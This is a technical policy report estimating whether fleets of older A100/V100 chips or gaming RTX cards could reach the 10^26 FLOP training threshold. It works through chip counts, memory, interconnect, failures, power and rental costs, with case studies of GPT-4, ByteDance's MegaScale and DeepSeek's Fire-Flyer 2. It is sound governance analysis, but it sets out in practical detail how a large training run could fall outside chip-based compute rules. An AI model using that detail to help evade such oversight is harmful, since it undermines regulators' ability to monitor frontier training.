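# Whether older or gaming GPUs could train an AI model at 10^26 FLOP

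## What a 10^26 FLOP training run demands of its chips

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, the largest maker, first sold them for video games. AI developers adopted them because training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and Nvidia now sells one line of chips for data centres and another for gamers. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

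California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act single out models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold also used in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. Most plans to govern AI hardware concern new data-centre chips. They leave out Nvidia's older data-centre chips, the V100 (2017) and A100 (2020), and gaming cards such as the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090. If a fleet of these could reach 10^26 FLOP, a rule that covered only new data-centre chips would not apply to the training run.

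Engineering determines whether a fleet of older or gaming GPUs could finish the run. Even if it could, the decision to use one would depend on cost and on what other chips the developer can get. A feasible run could be so wasteful that nobody with access to newer chips would attempt it, though someone without access might. The importance for governance depends on what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do and on how many of these chips exist outside the rules.

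### Counting operations

The time a training run takes is its total number of operations (FLOP) divided by the computer's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) ranked xAI's Colossus as the leading AI supercomputer as of March 2025, with 200,000 Nvidia chips and a combined rating of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At its rated speed, Colossus would perform 10^26 FLOP in just under six days.

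No machine reaches its rated speed in practice, and the advertised rating can itself be too high for training. A chip's peak throughput is its highest rated speed in 16-bit matrix arithmetic without sparsity, a feature that doubles the advertised figure by skipping zeros that fall in a fixed pattern. Training rarely benefits from sparsity. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, a 2024 note, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives the example of the H100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2022. The H100's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The speed relevant to training, without sparsity, is half that, and Clark says of the missing explanation, "you just have to know!" In 16-bit arithmetic the speed halves again, to about 989 trillion.

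Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak throughput used for the arithmetic the model needs. Chips lose the rest waiting for data or for one another.

The work in a run follows from two numbers: N, the model's parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and D, the tokens, or word fragments, in its training text. To process one token, the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the product to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. They then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This costs twice as much, because every layer needs one calculation for its own weights and another for the error signal it passes to the layer before. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

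training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI reports that Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At peak throughput, those chips could have performed 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so their utilisation was about 39% (own calculation). The rule omits some of the computation for long texts. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, N counts only the parameters used for each token.

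In his note, Clark applies the same quantities to 10^26 FLOP. On H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, he gets 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69 million at $2 an hour. On A100s, which have no 8-bit floating-point mode, he gets about 150 million chip-hours, or $119 million at $0.80 an hour. He then suggests adding 50% for bugs and cluster problems. His A100 figure assumes a generous 60% utilisation, based on what he calls "anecdata". If both chips use 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the run costs about $140 million on H100s and $178 million on A100s (own calculation, at his 2024 prices). The A100 run then costs about a quarter more, which a determined buyer could accept.

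The number of chips needed is the total chip-hours divided by the length of the run, which has a practical limit. GPT-4 trained for roughly 100 days. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because chips and methods keep improving and a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier.

### Which models have passed 10^26

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated above 10^26 FLOP, at 4.6 × 10^26. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 and was still the largest known run on Epoch AI's summary page in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but labels the figure speculative, with a plausible range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is below 10^26 on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, at 6.4 × 10^25, but with low confidence. When Epoch AI tested its method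 of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the typical error was a factor of 2.2, which is enough to put GPT-4.5 above 10^26.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in Chinese. His statement gives a reason to doubt that the count grew as fast as projected, and it also makes the estimate for the older Opus 4 look high.

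"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), the commenter Vladimir Nesov reads the statement as compatible with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

No publicly known model has passed 10^27 FLOP, though companies disclose little and have stronger models than the ones they release. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 GPUs. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

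McCandlish's disclosure raises a problem for governance. His colleague Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that better algorithms could let a developer stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, 机器之心 reports, though experiments and synthetic data would still take a lot of computing power. backslashN infers that international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters may have to cover smaller amounts of computing power than their designers assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on the level at which capabilities become dangerous. He estimates that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, matching it with the methods of late 2026 would still take 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but they put 10^26 FLOP close to the level of a leading model from mid-2026, so a fleet of old chips that could reach it would be worth worrying about.

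### Memory

Besides arithmetic speed, a run needs enough memory to hold the model, links fast enough to keep the chips synchronized, and hardware that keeps running for months.

The size of the model depends on how the developer divides the compute between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). A common reference point, from a 2022 DeepMind study, is 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into 6ND = 10^26 gives 120N² = 10^26, so the model would have about 0.91 trillion parameters and train on about 18 trillion tokens. Many developers now train smaller models on more tokens, which reduces the memory needed. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, used 38 tokens per parameter.

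Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight in 16-bit form, 2 for its gradient (the direction and size of the change it needs), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) keeps. A model with 0.91 trillion parameters needs about 15 TB. One full copy of the model in training, called a replica, fills the memory of roughly 180 A100s with 80 GB each, 460 V100s with 32 GB, or 610 RTX 4090s with 24 GB (own calculation).

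The chips also need memory for activations, the intermediate results they store during the forward pass and reuse during the backward pass. Engineers can discard most of these and recompute them later, which increases the arithmetic by up to a third. They can also save memory by splitting the precise weights and the running averages across all the replicas, so that each replica holds only 4 bytes per parameter and a small share of the rest. That lowers the minimum to about 46 A100s, 115 V100s or 150 RTX 4090s.

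Mixture-of-experts models need more memory, because the chips must hold every parameter, including those that a given token skips. Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus models have about 450 billion active parameters. If the total is eight times that, as he assumes, the training state takes up about 58 TB, and each replica would need about 2,400 RTX 4090s without the splitting.

None of these requirements excludes a chip outright. If each chip has little memory, more chips must work closely together, which demands more of the links between them. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a run of 10^27 FLOP uses ten times the compute of one at 10^26 but needs only 3.2 times the memory.

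### What the chips send one another

Engineers divide a training run among chips in three main ways, which they usually combine. These methods differ greatly in how much data the chips must exchange. As an illustration, suppose the 0.91-trillion-parameter model has 116 layers and represents each token as a list of 25,600 numbers. The calculations that follow are this report's own.

**Data parallelism** gives each replica a different part of the training text. After every step, the replicas average their gradients so they all make the same update. The gradients total 1.8 TB, and with the standard averaging method each replica sends about twice that, which is 20 GB per A100 or 6 GB per RTX 4090 when split among its chips. At 16 million tokens per step, the run takes 1.1 million steps, and finishing in 100 days allows 7.6 seconds per step. Each A100 must therefore send about 21 gigabits per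 second on average, and each RTX 4090 about 6. Data-centre networks can easily handle this traffic, but home internet connections are far too slow. Using more tokens per step or averaging less often reduces the traffic.

**Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips, called a stage, a consecutive set of layers. A stage sends the next one only the activations from its last layer, and later receives an error signal of the same size. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, that is 210 MB in each direction. A pipeline of 16 stages has 15 boundaries, so each passage requires 30 transfers. Its weakness is that the last stages sit idle while the pipeline fills, and the first stages sit idle while it drains.

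**Tensor parallelism** splits the tables inside each layer so that several chips work on the same multiplication. Each chip produces a partial result, and the group has to add these together before continuing. This usually happens four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and each exchange involves a block of the same size, 210 MB. Over 116 layers, that makes 464 exchanges for each forward and backward pass, and the chips can do little useful work while they wait.

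Engineers therefore use tensor parallelism within a server, where the interconnect (the links between chips) is fastest, and use pipeline and data parallelism across the slower network between servers. This arrangement is harder with chips that have little memory or slow links, because a server with eight of them holds less of the model or exchanges partial results more slowly.

### Keeping the fleet running

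In ordinary training, all the replicas wait for one another at every step, so one failed chip can halt the whole job. The job's mean time to failure is inversely proportional to the number of chips. If each chip, with its share of the server, fails on average once in ten years, a fleet of 10,000 has a failure about every nine hours, and a fleet of 100,000 about every 53 minutes (own calculation, assuming independent failures).

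After a failure, training restarts from a checkpoint, a saved state of the run that takes up about 11 TB for the example model. Each time, the run loses the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to find the fault, swap the machine and reload. A run on slower chips needs more of them, so it stops more often.

### The chips side by side

The table gives Nvidia's ratings, with the H100 for comparison. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. Link speeds are totals for both directions. NVLink is Nvidia's own connection between GPUs, and PCIe is the general-purpose slot found in most computers.

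| Chip | Peak throughput (TFLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (SXM2) | 125 | 32 GB | 0.90 TB/s | 300 GB/s, NVLink | 300 W |
| A100 (SXM) | 312 | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 600 GB/s, NVLink | 400 W |
| RTX 3090 | 71 | 24 GB | 0.94 TB/s | 64 GB/s, PCIe 4.0 | 350 W |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 24 GB | 1.01 TB/s | 64 GB/s, PCIe 4.0 | 450 W |
| RTX 5090 | 210 | 32 GB | 1.79 TB/s | 128 GB/s, PCIe 5.0 | 575 W |
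| H100 (SXM) | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s, NVLink | 700 W |

For the gaming cards, these speeds assume the chip keeps its running totals in 32 bits, as training normally requires. Nvidia also quotes speeds twice as high for 16-bit totals. The RTX 3090 can also use an NVLink bridge, but only to join two cards, and Nvidia dropped NVLink support from the two later models.

In raw arithmetic, an RTX 4090 is faster than a V100 and about half as fast as an A100. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory, is similar to the A100's relative to its speed. It can perform 164 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, against 153 for the A100. Its links to other chips are much slower relative to its speed. An RTX 4090 can perform about 2,600 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from a neighbouring chip, against 520 for an A100, so it needs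 five times as much work per byte exchanged to stay equally busy. The V100 does best on this measure, at about 420, but it is slow and has a small memory.

Electricity is the other running cost. At 40% utilisation and full rated power, 10^26 FLOP takes about 49 GWh on H100s, 89 on A100s, 167 on V100s, 190 on RTX 4090s or 5090s, and 340 on RTX 3090s (own calculation, for the chips alone). Servers and cooling add a lot to this, and Epoch AI allows 1,700 W in total for each 700 W H100. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the RTX 4090s, excluding servers and cooling, would cost about $15 million, much less than Clark's estimates for renting data-centre chips.

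## GPT-4's run on A100s and the chip counts it implies

A training run on A100s has already come within a factor of five of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, before H100s were available in quantity, apparently on a large cluster of A100s. It is the best-known example of large-scale training on these chips, though nearly every detail of the run comes from leaks.

### The evidence on GPT-4's hardware

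OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, the chips it trained on or the length of the run. Patel and Wong (2023) wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that they had gathered such details "from many sources". SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research service, published the article but kept the training figures for paying subscribers. Summaries apparently derived from it have circulated since. One of them, *GPT-4 Tokens*, gives about 25,000 A100s, a run of 90 to 100 days, utilisation of 32% to 36%, and a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. It attributes part of the low utilisation to "an absurd number of failures" that forced OpenAI to restart from checkpoints.

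Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP may not be independent confirmation. Epoch AI calculated it from the hardware and training duration, which OpenAI has not disclosed, and labels the result low-precision.

The leaked figures are consistent with one another. Copies of the leak also give about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which imply 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP under the 6ND rule. At peak throughput, 25,000 A100s could perform 6.1 to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 to 100 days. The training compute is 32% to 36% of that, the same as the leaked utilisation (own calculation). Whoever compiled the figures may therefore have calculated the utilisation from the others, without any measurement from OpenAI.

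Other evidence is limited. Pilz and colleagues list a Microsoft supercomputer in Iowa as the likely training site, based on a 2023 press report. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reports that Huang said in March 2024 that a model with trillions of parameters would take about 3 × 10^25 operations to train. That is the right order of magnitude for GPT-4, but it is a round number for a class of models. Some commentators have put OpenAI's cluster at only 10,000 A100s. A cluster of that size would have needed about six months at 40% utilisation to train GPT-4, so the estimate of total operations is probably more reliable than the chip count.

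According to the leak, OpenAI fitted the model into the A100s' memory by spreading each layer over the eight chips of a server, the most that NVLink connected, and running the layers through a pipeline of 15 such servers. That makes 120 chips per replica and about 208 replicas. If the leaked total of 1.8 trillion parameters is right, the weights and gradients alone would take up 7.2 TB, at a combined 4 bytes per parameter, of the 9.6 TB on 120 A100s with 80 GB each (own calculation). The rest of the training state would not fit in the remaining memory, which is consistent with the leak's suggestion that OpenAI split the optimiser's data across the replicas.

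### MegaScale and the utilisation A100s can reach

A large A100 fleet can probably run at more than a third of its peak speed, which would reduce the number of chips needed for 10^26 FLOP. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs at 55.2% utilisation. Nvidia's open-source training software, Megatron-LM, reached 41.2% with the same model and number of chips. The GPUs were probably A100s, since the reported speeds fit the A100's rating (own calculation) and ByteDance's largest training cluster in September 2023 had more than 10,000 chips of that generation.

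In a smaller test on 256 GPUs, ByteDance added its improvements one at a time, and utilisation rose from 47.7% to 65.3%. The largest gain, 6.2 percentage points, came from sending data while the chips were still calculating, which reduced their idle time. Another 5.6 points came from changing the model. ByteDance ran the two halves of each layer at the same time instead of one after the other, and used only a limited window of earlier text when processing each token. Processing three times as much text per step added 3 points, and faster code and other fixes added the remaining 2.8. A developer who wanted a different kind of model would lose some of these gains. Even so, the result on 12,288 GPUs is close to the 60% that SemiAnalysis gave in January 2023 as the upper bound for training language models on A100s.

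Utilisation also fell as ByteDance added chips. With the amount of text per step held constant, it dropped from 59.1% on 3,072 GPUs to 55.2% on 12,288, because each chip had less arithmetic to do between exchanges. Megatron-LM's utilisation fell further, from 48.7% to 41.2%. An A100 fleet able to reach 10^26 FLOP in three months would be about eight times larger than the largest in these tests. In ByteDance's tests with a 530-billion-parameter model, utilisation barely fell when the text per step grew along with the number of GPUs. This suggests a partial remedy, but a model eventually learns less from each token as the steps get bigger. In ByteDance's trials on a 13-billion-parameter model, a different optimiser allowed steps four times as large with no loss of quality.

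These are benchmark speeds, measured while everything was working. ByteDance also reports a production run that lasted several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs and restarted over 100 times. On average, the system took less than ten minutes to detect a fault and run diagnostic tests, and it made up the lost work within another 15 minutes. The run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. If it was as fast as the benchmark, its utilisation over the whole period was about 50% (own calculation), about 1.5 times GPT-4's.

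Part of the improvement came from routine fixes. Setting up communication among 2,048 GPUs with Megatron-LM took 1,047 seconds, a delay that every restart would repeat. ByteDance cut this to under 5 seconds, and setup on more than 10,000 GPUs took under 30 seconds. It also found that about 0.5% of its machines were substantially slower than the others and slowed the entire job.

It is therefore reasonable, and somewhat cautious, to assume 40% for a well-run A100 fleet. Pilz and colleagues use the same figure to estimate how large a computer the biggest training runs need.

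### From a training run to a number of chips

One formula gives the chip count:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak throughput × utilisation × seconds)

GPT-4's training run provides a check on the compute formula. At 34% utilisation, 25,000 A100s with a peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s each would perform 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days (8.2 million seconds). The ends of the leaked ranges give 1.9 and 2.4 × 10^25. The leaked utilisation may itself have been calculated with this formula, so the agreement is weak evidence of what OpenAI actually did.

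The formula is more useful for testing other claims. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, a developer in 2023 could have repeated the run on about 8,192 H100s in 55 days. In 16-bit arithmetic, that would require 56% utilisation, which is optimistic for a run of that size. If the chips did most of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed, 28% would be enough (own calculation).

The table below applies the formula to each chip (own calculations, rounded). All columns assume 16-bit arithmetic.

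| Chip | 10^26 in 90 days, 40% utilisation | 10^26 in 90 days, 30% | 10^26 in 180 days, 40% | 10^26 in one year, 40% | 10^27 in 90 days, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32,500 | 43,300 | 16,300 | 8,000 | 325,000 |
| A100 | 103,000 | 137,000 | 51,500 | 25,400 | 1.03 million |
| RTX 5090 | 153,000 | 204,000 | 76,500 | 37,700 | 1.53 million |
| RTX 4090 | 195,000 | 260,000 | 97,400 | 48,000 | 1.95 million |
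| V100 | 257,000 | 343,000 | 129,000 | 63,400 | 2.57 million |
| RTX 3090 | 450,000 | 600,000 | 226,000 | 112,000 | 4.5 million |

The A100 fleet would have 103,000 chips, four times as many as the cluster attributed to GPT-4 and about half as many as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. The number of chips alone would not stop a company that can already build at that scale. The RTX 4090 fleet would be about as large as Colossus, and the V100 and RTX 3090 fleets would be larger. Training with 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would take more than a million of any older chip or gaming card in the table. Over a full year, it would take about 254,000 A100s or 480,000 RTX 4090s.

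Assuming 40% utilisation for every chip probably overstates what gaming cards can achieve, because the links between them are much slower. The number of chips needed is inversely proportional to utilisation, so if RTX 4090s managed only 20%, the 90-day run would take 390,000 of them.

The table also covers only the final training run, but developers need computing power beforehand to test designs and data. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned AI supercomputers consistently had ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. A developer whose whole fleet was just big enough for one 90-day run would have to stop its experiments during the run or borrow machines from someone else.

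### How long a run can last

A longer training run can make up for having fewer chips. At its reported utilisation, GPT-4's cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 14 months. At the 50% utilisation suggested by ByteDance's production run, it would take just under ten months. Reaching 10^27 FLOP at the reported utilisation would take 12 years (own calculations).

No leading developer would choose to wait that long. In December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in Epoch AI's *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size a month. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about six days. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

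A simple model quantifies Epoch AI's argument against training runs longer than about nine months. Suppose a developer wants the best possible AI model by a certain date and starts training L years before it. The number of operations the run performs is proportional to L. But the developer must use the chips and methods available at the start, and each year of delay would have multiplied what the same money buys by some factor g. The value of the run is then proportional to L ÷ g^L, which is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln g.

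Pilz and colleagues cite a trend in which the 16-bit speed of AI chips grows by a factor of 1.38 each year. If only chips improved, the best run length would be about three years. Methods also improve, and much faster. If, for illustration, each year's advances in methods triple what a developer gets from an operation, g is about 4.1 (1.38 × 3) and the best length is eight and a half months, close to Epoch AI's limit (own calculation).

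For a developer who can't buy newer chips, waiting brings better methods but not better hardware, so g falls to 3 and the best run length rises to 11 months. In this model, a 14-month run is worth only about 4% less than an 11-month one, though a two-year run is worth a third less. Nine months is a sensible limit for a company that renews its hardware every year or two, but a developer restricted to A100s has much less reason to keep to it.

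The reason weakens further if progress in methods slows down, or if the developer can adopt some of the new methods partway through. A developer can fairly easily change the data and training settings during a run, but not the model's basic design. Competition also matters. A company that has to sell the best model on the market loses a great deal by finishing a year late, but a government that wants a particular capability may not mind. An agreement that held everyone else's training runs below a threshold would remove most of the disadvantage of being slow.

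Pilz and colleagues cite a trend in which the duration of the ten largest training runs grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year between 2019 and 2025.

### Power

Older chips also need a larger power connection because they use more electricity. Colossus used about 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1,500 W per 700 W chip, including servers and cooling. If the same ratio holds for other fleets, the 90-day run at 10^26 FLOP needs about 49 MW on H100s, 88 MW on A100s, and roughly 165 MW on V100s, 190 MW on RTX 4090s or 5090s, and 340 MW on RTX 3090s (own calculation). On this basis, GPT-4's cluster drew about 21 MW.

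All of these fleets except the RTX 3090 one are smaller than Colossus. They are still large industrial sites, and getting a power connection of 100 MW or more can take longer than getting the chips. Spreading the run over a year cuts the A100 fleet's demand to about 22 MW, though the total energy stays the same.

Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, widens the gap. Nvidia rates it at about 2,250 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,000 W. About 14,300 B200s could do the 90-day run on 31 MW, roughly a third of the power the A100s need.

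Lower-precision arithmetic adds to the newer chips' lead. The H100 and B200 both double their speed in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and the B200 doubles it again in 4-bit. The A100, V100 and RTX 3090 support neither format, but the RTX 4090 supports 8-bit and the RTX 5090 supports both. The full doubling is an upper limit, because developers keep the more sensitive parts of the calculation in 16 or 32 bits. The 10^26 thresholds count operations the same way at any precision, so a fleet that can train in 8 bits reaches them sooner.

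### What the run would cost to rent in 2026

At Clark's 2024 prices, the A100 run would cost about a quarter more than the H100 run at equal utilisation. The market has since changed. The H100 price index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to about $2.80 in late 2025, but by February 2026 H100s for immediate rental had sold out amid a shortage of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage to soaring use of Anthropic's Claude and of open models, and to new money raised by AI companies.

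The newest chips have become especially expensive. On 28 November 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and a B200 for $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). In early September, a different index had the B200 at $6.75, according to 정's Korean-language report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). These prices are rough guides. In mid-October, one index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

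The next table compares fleets for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation (own calculations). The H100 and B200 rents use the late-November prices. The A100 rents use a range from Clark's $0.80 an hour to the $1.50 that SemiAnalysis found in its early-2023 surveys. The 8-bit rows assume that the whole run can use 8-bit arithmetic, so they are best cases.

| Fleet | Chips | Power, with servers and cooling | Chip-hours | Rent |
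|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 103,000 | 88 MW | 223 million | $178–334 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 32,500 | 49 MW | 70 million | $207 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 16,300 | 24 MW | 35 million | $104 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 14,300 | 31 MW | 31 million | $294 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 7,100 | 15 MW | 15 million | $147 million |

For 16-bit training, A100s are cheaper than H100s if A100s rent for less than about $0.93 an hour, and cheaper than B200s if they rent for less than about $1.32. Training in 8-bit halves both thresholds. At late-2026 prices, a developer who can use 8-bit arithmetic still has a strong reason to prefer H100s, but the advantage of the newest chips is less clear.

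Sources disagree about how much faster the B200 trains models than the H100. In late November, the B200 cost 3.2 times as much per hour, but its rated 16-bit speed is only 2.3 times as high. At the launch, Nvidia's Ian Buck said that Blackwell chips would train models four times faster than the H100's generation (Wong 2024, Data Center Knowledge). At that speed, the B200 would be the better buy even at 3.2 times the price. But Patel and Nishball (2025) tested more than 2,000 H100s and warned in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that such comparisons "are not as simple as Nvidia would have you believe".

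The A100 cost range is based on old prices, and the real cost in 2026 may well be near the top of it. In August, the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that earlier generations of chips were renting "at or above" their prices from years ago, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully utilised.

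Someone who owned the chips would pay about $15 million for the A100 run's electricity, including servers and cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour (own calculation). The main expense would be the rent lost by not leasing the chips to someone else, which is at least $178 million at the prices in the table. A commercial owner would count that lost rent, but a state that already had the machines, or a company that could not legally lease them out, might count little beyond the electricity bill.

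## DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 A100s with cheaper, slower links

GPT-4's reported cluster and ByteDance's both used servers in which NVLink joins all eight GPUs. Someone building a cluster from older chips might have to use weaker links. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, chose weaker links to save money when it built Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of A100s, in 2021. Two years later it set up the AI company DeepSeek, which later used the cluster for language models. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) described the cluster in August 2024, when it had 10,000 chips.

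High-Flyer did not design the cluster for large language models. Many popular models in 2021 had fewer than a billion parameters and fitted easily into the 40 GB of memory on each chip. *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), a paper from NSDPI at the University of Virginia, dates the purchase of the chips to 2020, well before the US restricted their export to China.

### A cheaper server and a smaller network

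Nvidia sells the A100 in two forms. The SXM version sits on a board that holds eight chips and connects them all with NVLink, and the PCIe version plugs into an ordinary slot. High-Flyer put eight PCIe A100s in each of about 1,250 servers. The eight A100s in a server share one network card, which carries 200 gigabits per second over InfiniBand, a fast type of data-centre network. Nvidia's server, the DGX A100, has nine of these network cards. The table shows An and colleagues' comparison, with costs in relative units.

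| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per server | 8 PCIe A100s, 40 GB | 8 SXM A100s, 40 GB |
| Network cards per server | 1 | 9 |
| NVLink | None at first, later between pairs | Among all eight |
| Measured 16-bit matrix speed per GPU | 220 TFLOP/s | 263 TFLOP/s |
| Average power per server | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Network switches for 10,000 GPUs | 122 | 1,320 |
| Cost of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
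| Cost of network | 350 | 4,000 |

The PCIe and SXM versions of the A100 have the same rated peak of 312 TFLOP/s, but the PCIe version has a lower power limit and reaches only about 83% of the SXM version's speed in practice. Each Fire-Flyer 2 server costs about 60% as much as a DGX, and the whole cluster costs about half as much as one built from DGX servers. The cluster therefore costs about 40% less per unit of matrix speed (own calculation). This comparison somewhat favours Fire-Flyer 2, because a buyer of DGX servers could also have spent less on the network.

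The cluster needs few switches for two reasons. Each server has one network card, while a DGX server has one per GPU, so the network has an eighth as many GPU connections to serve. High-Flyer also split the network into two zones of about 600 GPU servers each, with only a few links between them. Within a zone, 40 "leaf" switches connect to the servers and 20 "spine" switches connect the leaves, so any server can reach any other at full speed. Without the split, a network of the same size would have needed three layers and 200 switches.

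The cluster draws a little over 3 MW, including switches and storage but apparently not cooling. That is 300 to 400 W per GPU, far below the 860 W per A100 assumed earlier, which included servers and cooling. The server measurements come from training ResNet, an image-recognition model, and training a language model would probably draw more power. Even so, the PCIe version makes an A100 fleet easier to power.

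### Adding gradients on the CPU

NCCL, Nvidia's standard library for averaging gradients across replicas, performed poorly on these servers. It passes data around a ring of GPUs, so each piece crosses every GPU's PCIe link about twice in each direction. The servers' AMD processors slowed it further because they could move data between a GPU and the network card at only about 9 GB/s, well under half the card's capacity.

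The engineers wrote a replacement, HFReduce, that moves the work to the server's main processor (CPU):

1. As soon as a GPU has calculated some gradients, it copies them to the server's main memory and carries on with its own calculations.
2. The CPU adds up the gradients from the eight GPUs.
3. The servers combine their sums over the network. They form a tree in which each server adds what it receives to its own sum and passes the result on, until the total reaches the top and travels back down. Two overlapping trees share the work.
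4. The CPU sends the total back to its eight GPUs.

With HFReduce, each piece of data crosses a GPU's PCIe link only once in each direction, and the GPUs spend no processing power on the additions. In tests with 16 to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce exchanged data between servers at 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for NCCL. VGG16, an older image-recognition model, trained in half the time.

The speed of the server's main memory limits HFReduce to at most 13.3 GB/s, because each gigabyte of gradients per GPU requires 24 GB of reads and writes in that memory, which handles about 320 GB/s in practice. HFReduce runs below this limit partly because two of the eight GPUs share one connection to the CPU.

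HFReduce's 8 GB/s would be fast enough for a much larger model. If each GPU held 5 billion parameters, its gradients would be 10 GB, and HFReduce would need about 1.3 seconds to combine them. The example run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days allowed 7.6 seconds per step, and most of the exchange can happen while the GPUs are still working backwards through the model (own calculation).

### Splitting the model with HaiScale

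HFReduce averages gradients but does not help a model fit into memory, so the engineers wrote HaiScale, a set of tools for dividing up the training. *haiscale* (小杞, 2022), an introduction in Chinese on High-Flyer's website, describes how a developer can split 16 GPUs into two groups of eight, run a pipeline within each group and use data parallelism between them. Another tool moves some activations to the server's main memory and fetches them back when the GPU needs them.

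Pipelines created a new problem because the eight GPUs in a server shared one network card, so sending activations at the same time would slow their transfers. An and colleagues solved it by assigning the eight GPUs to different replicas and staggering the transfers. If those GPUs hold the same layers, this also suits HFReduce, because the CPU can merge their eight sets of gradients into one before sending them over the network.

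HaiScale also offers fully sharded training, in which each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the model. The GPUs collect each layer's weights from one another before calculating that layer and discard them afterwards. HaiScale fetches the next layer's weights while the GPUs calculate the current one, which helped it train GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019, in nearly half the time the standard PyTorch software took. HaiScale kept 95% of its efficiency when going from 16 to 128 GPUs.

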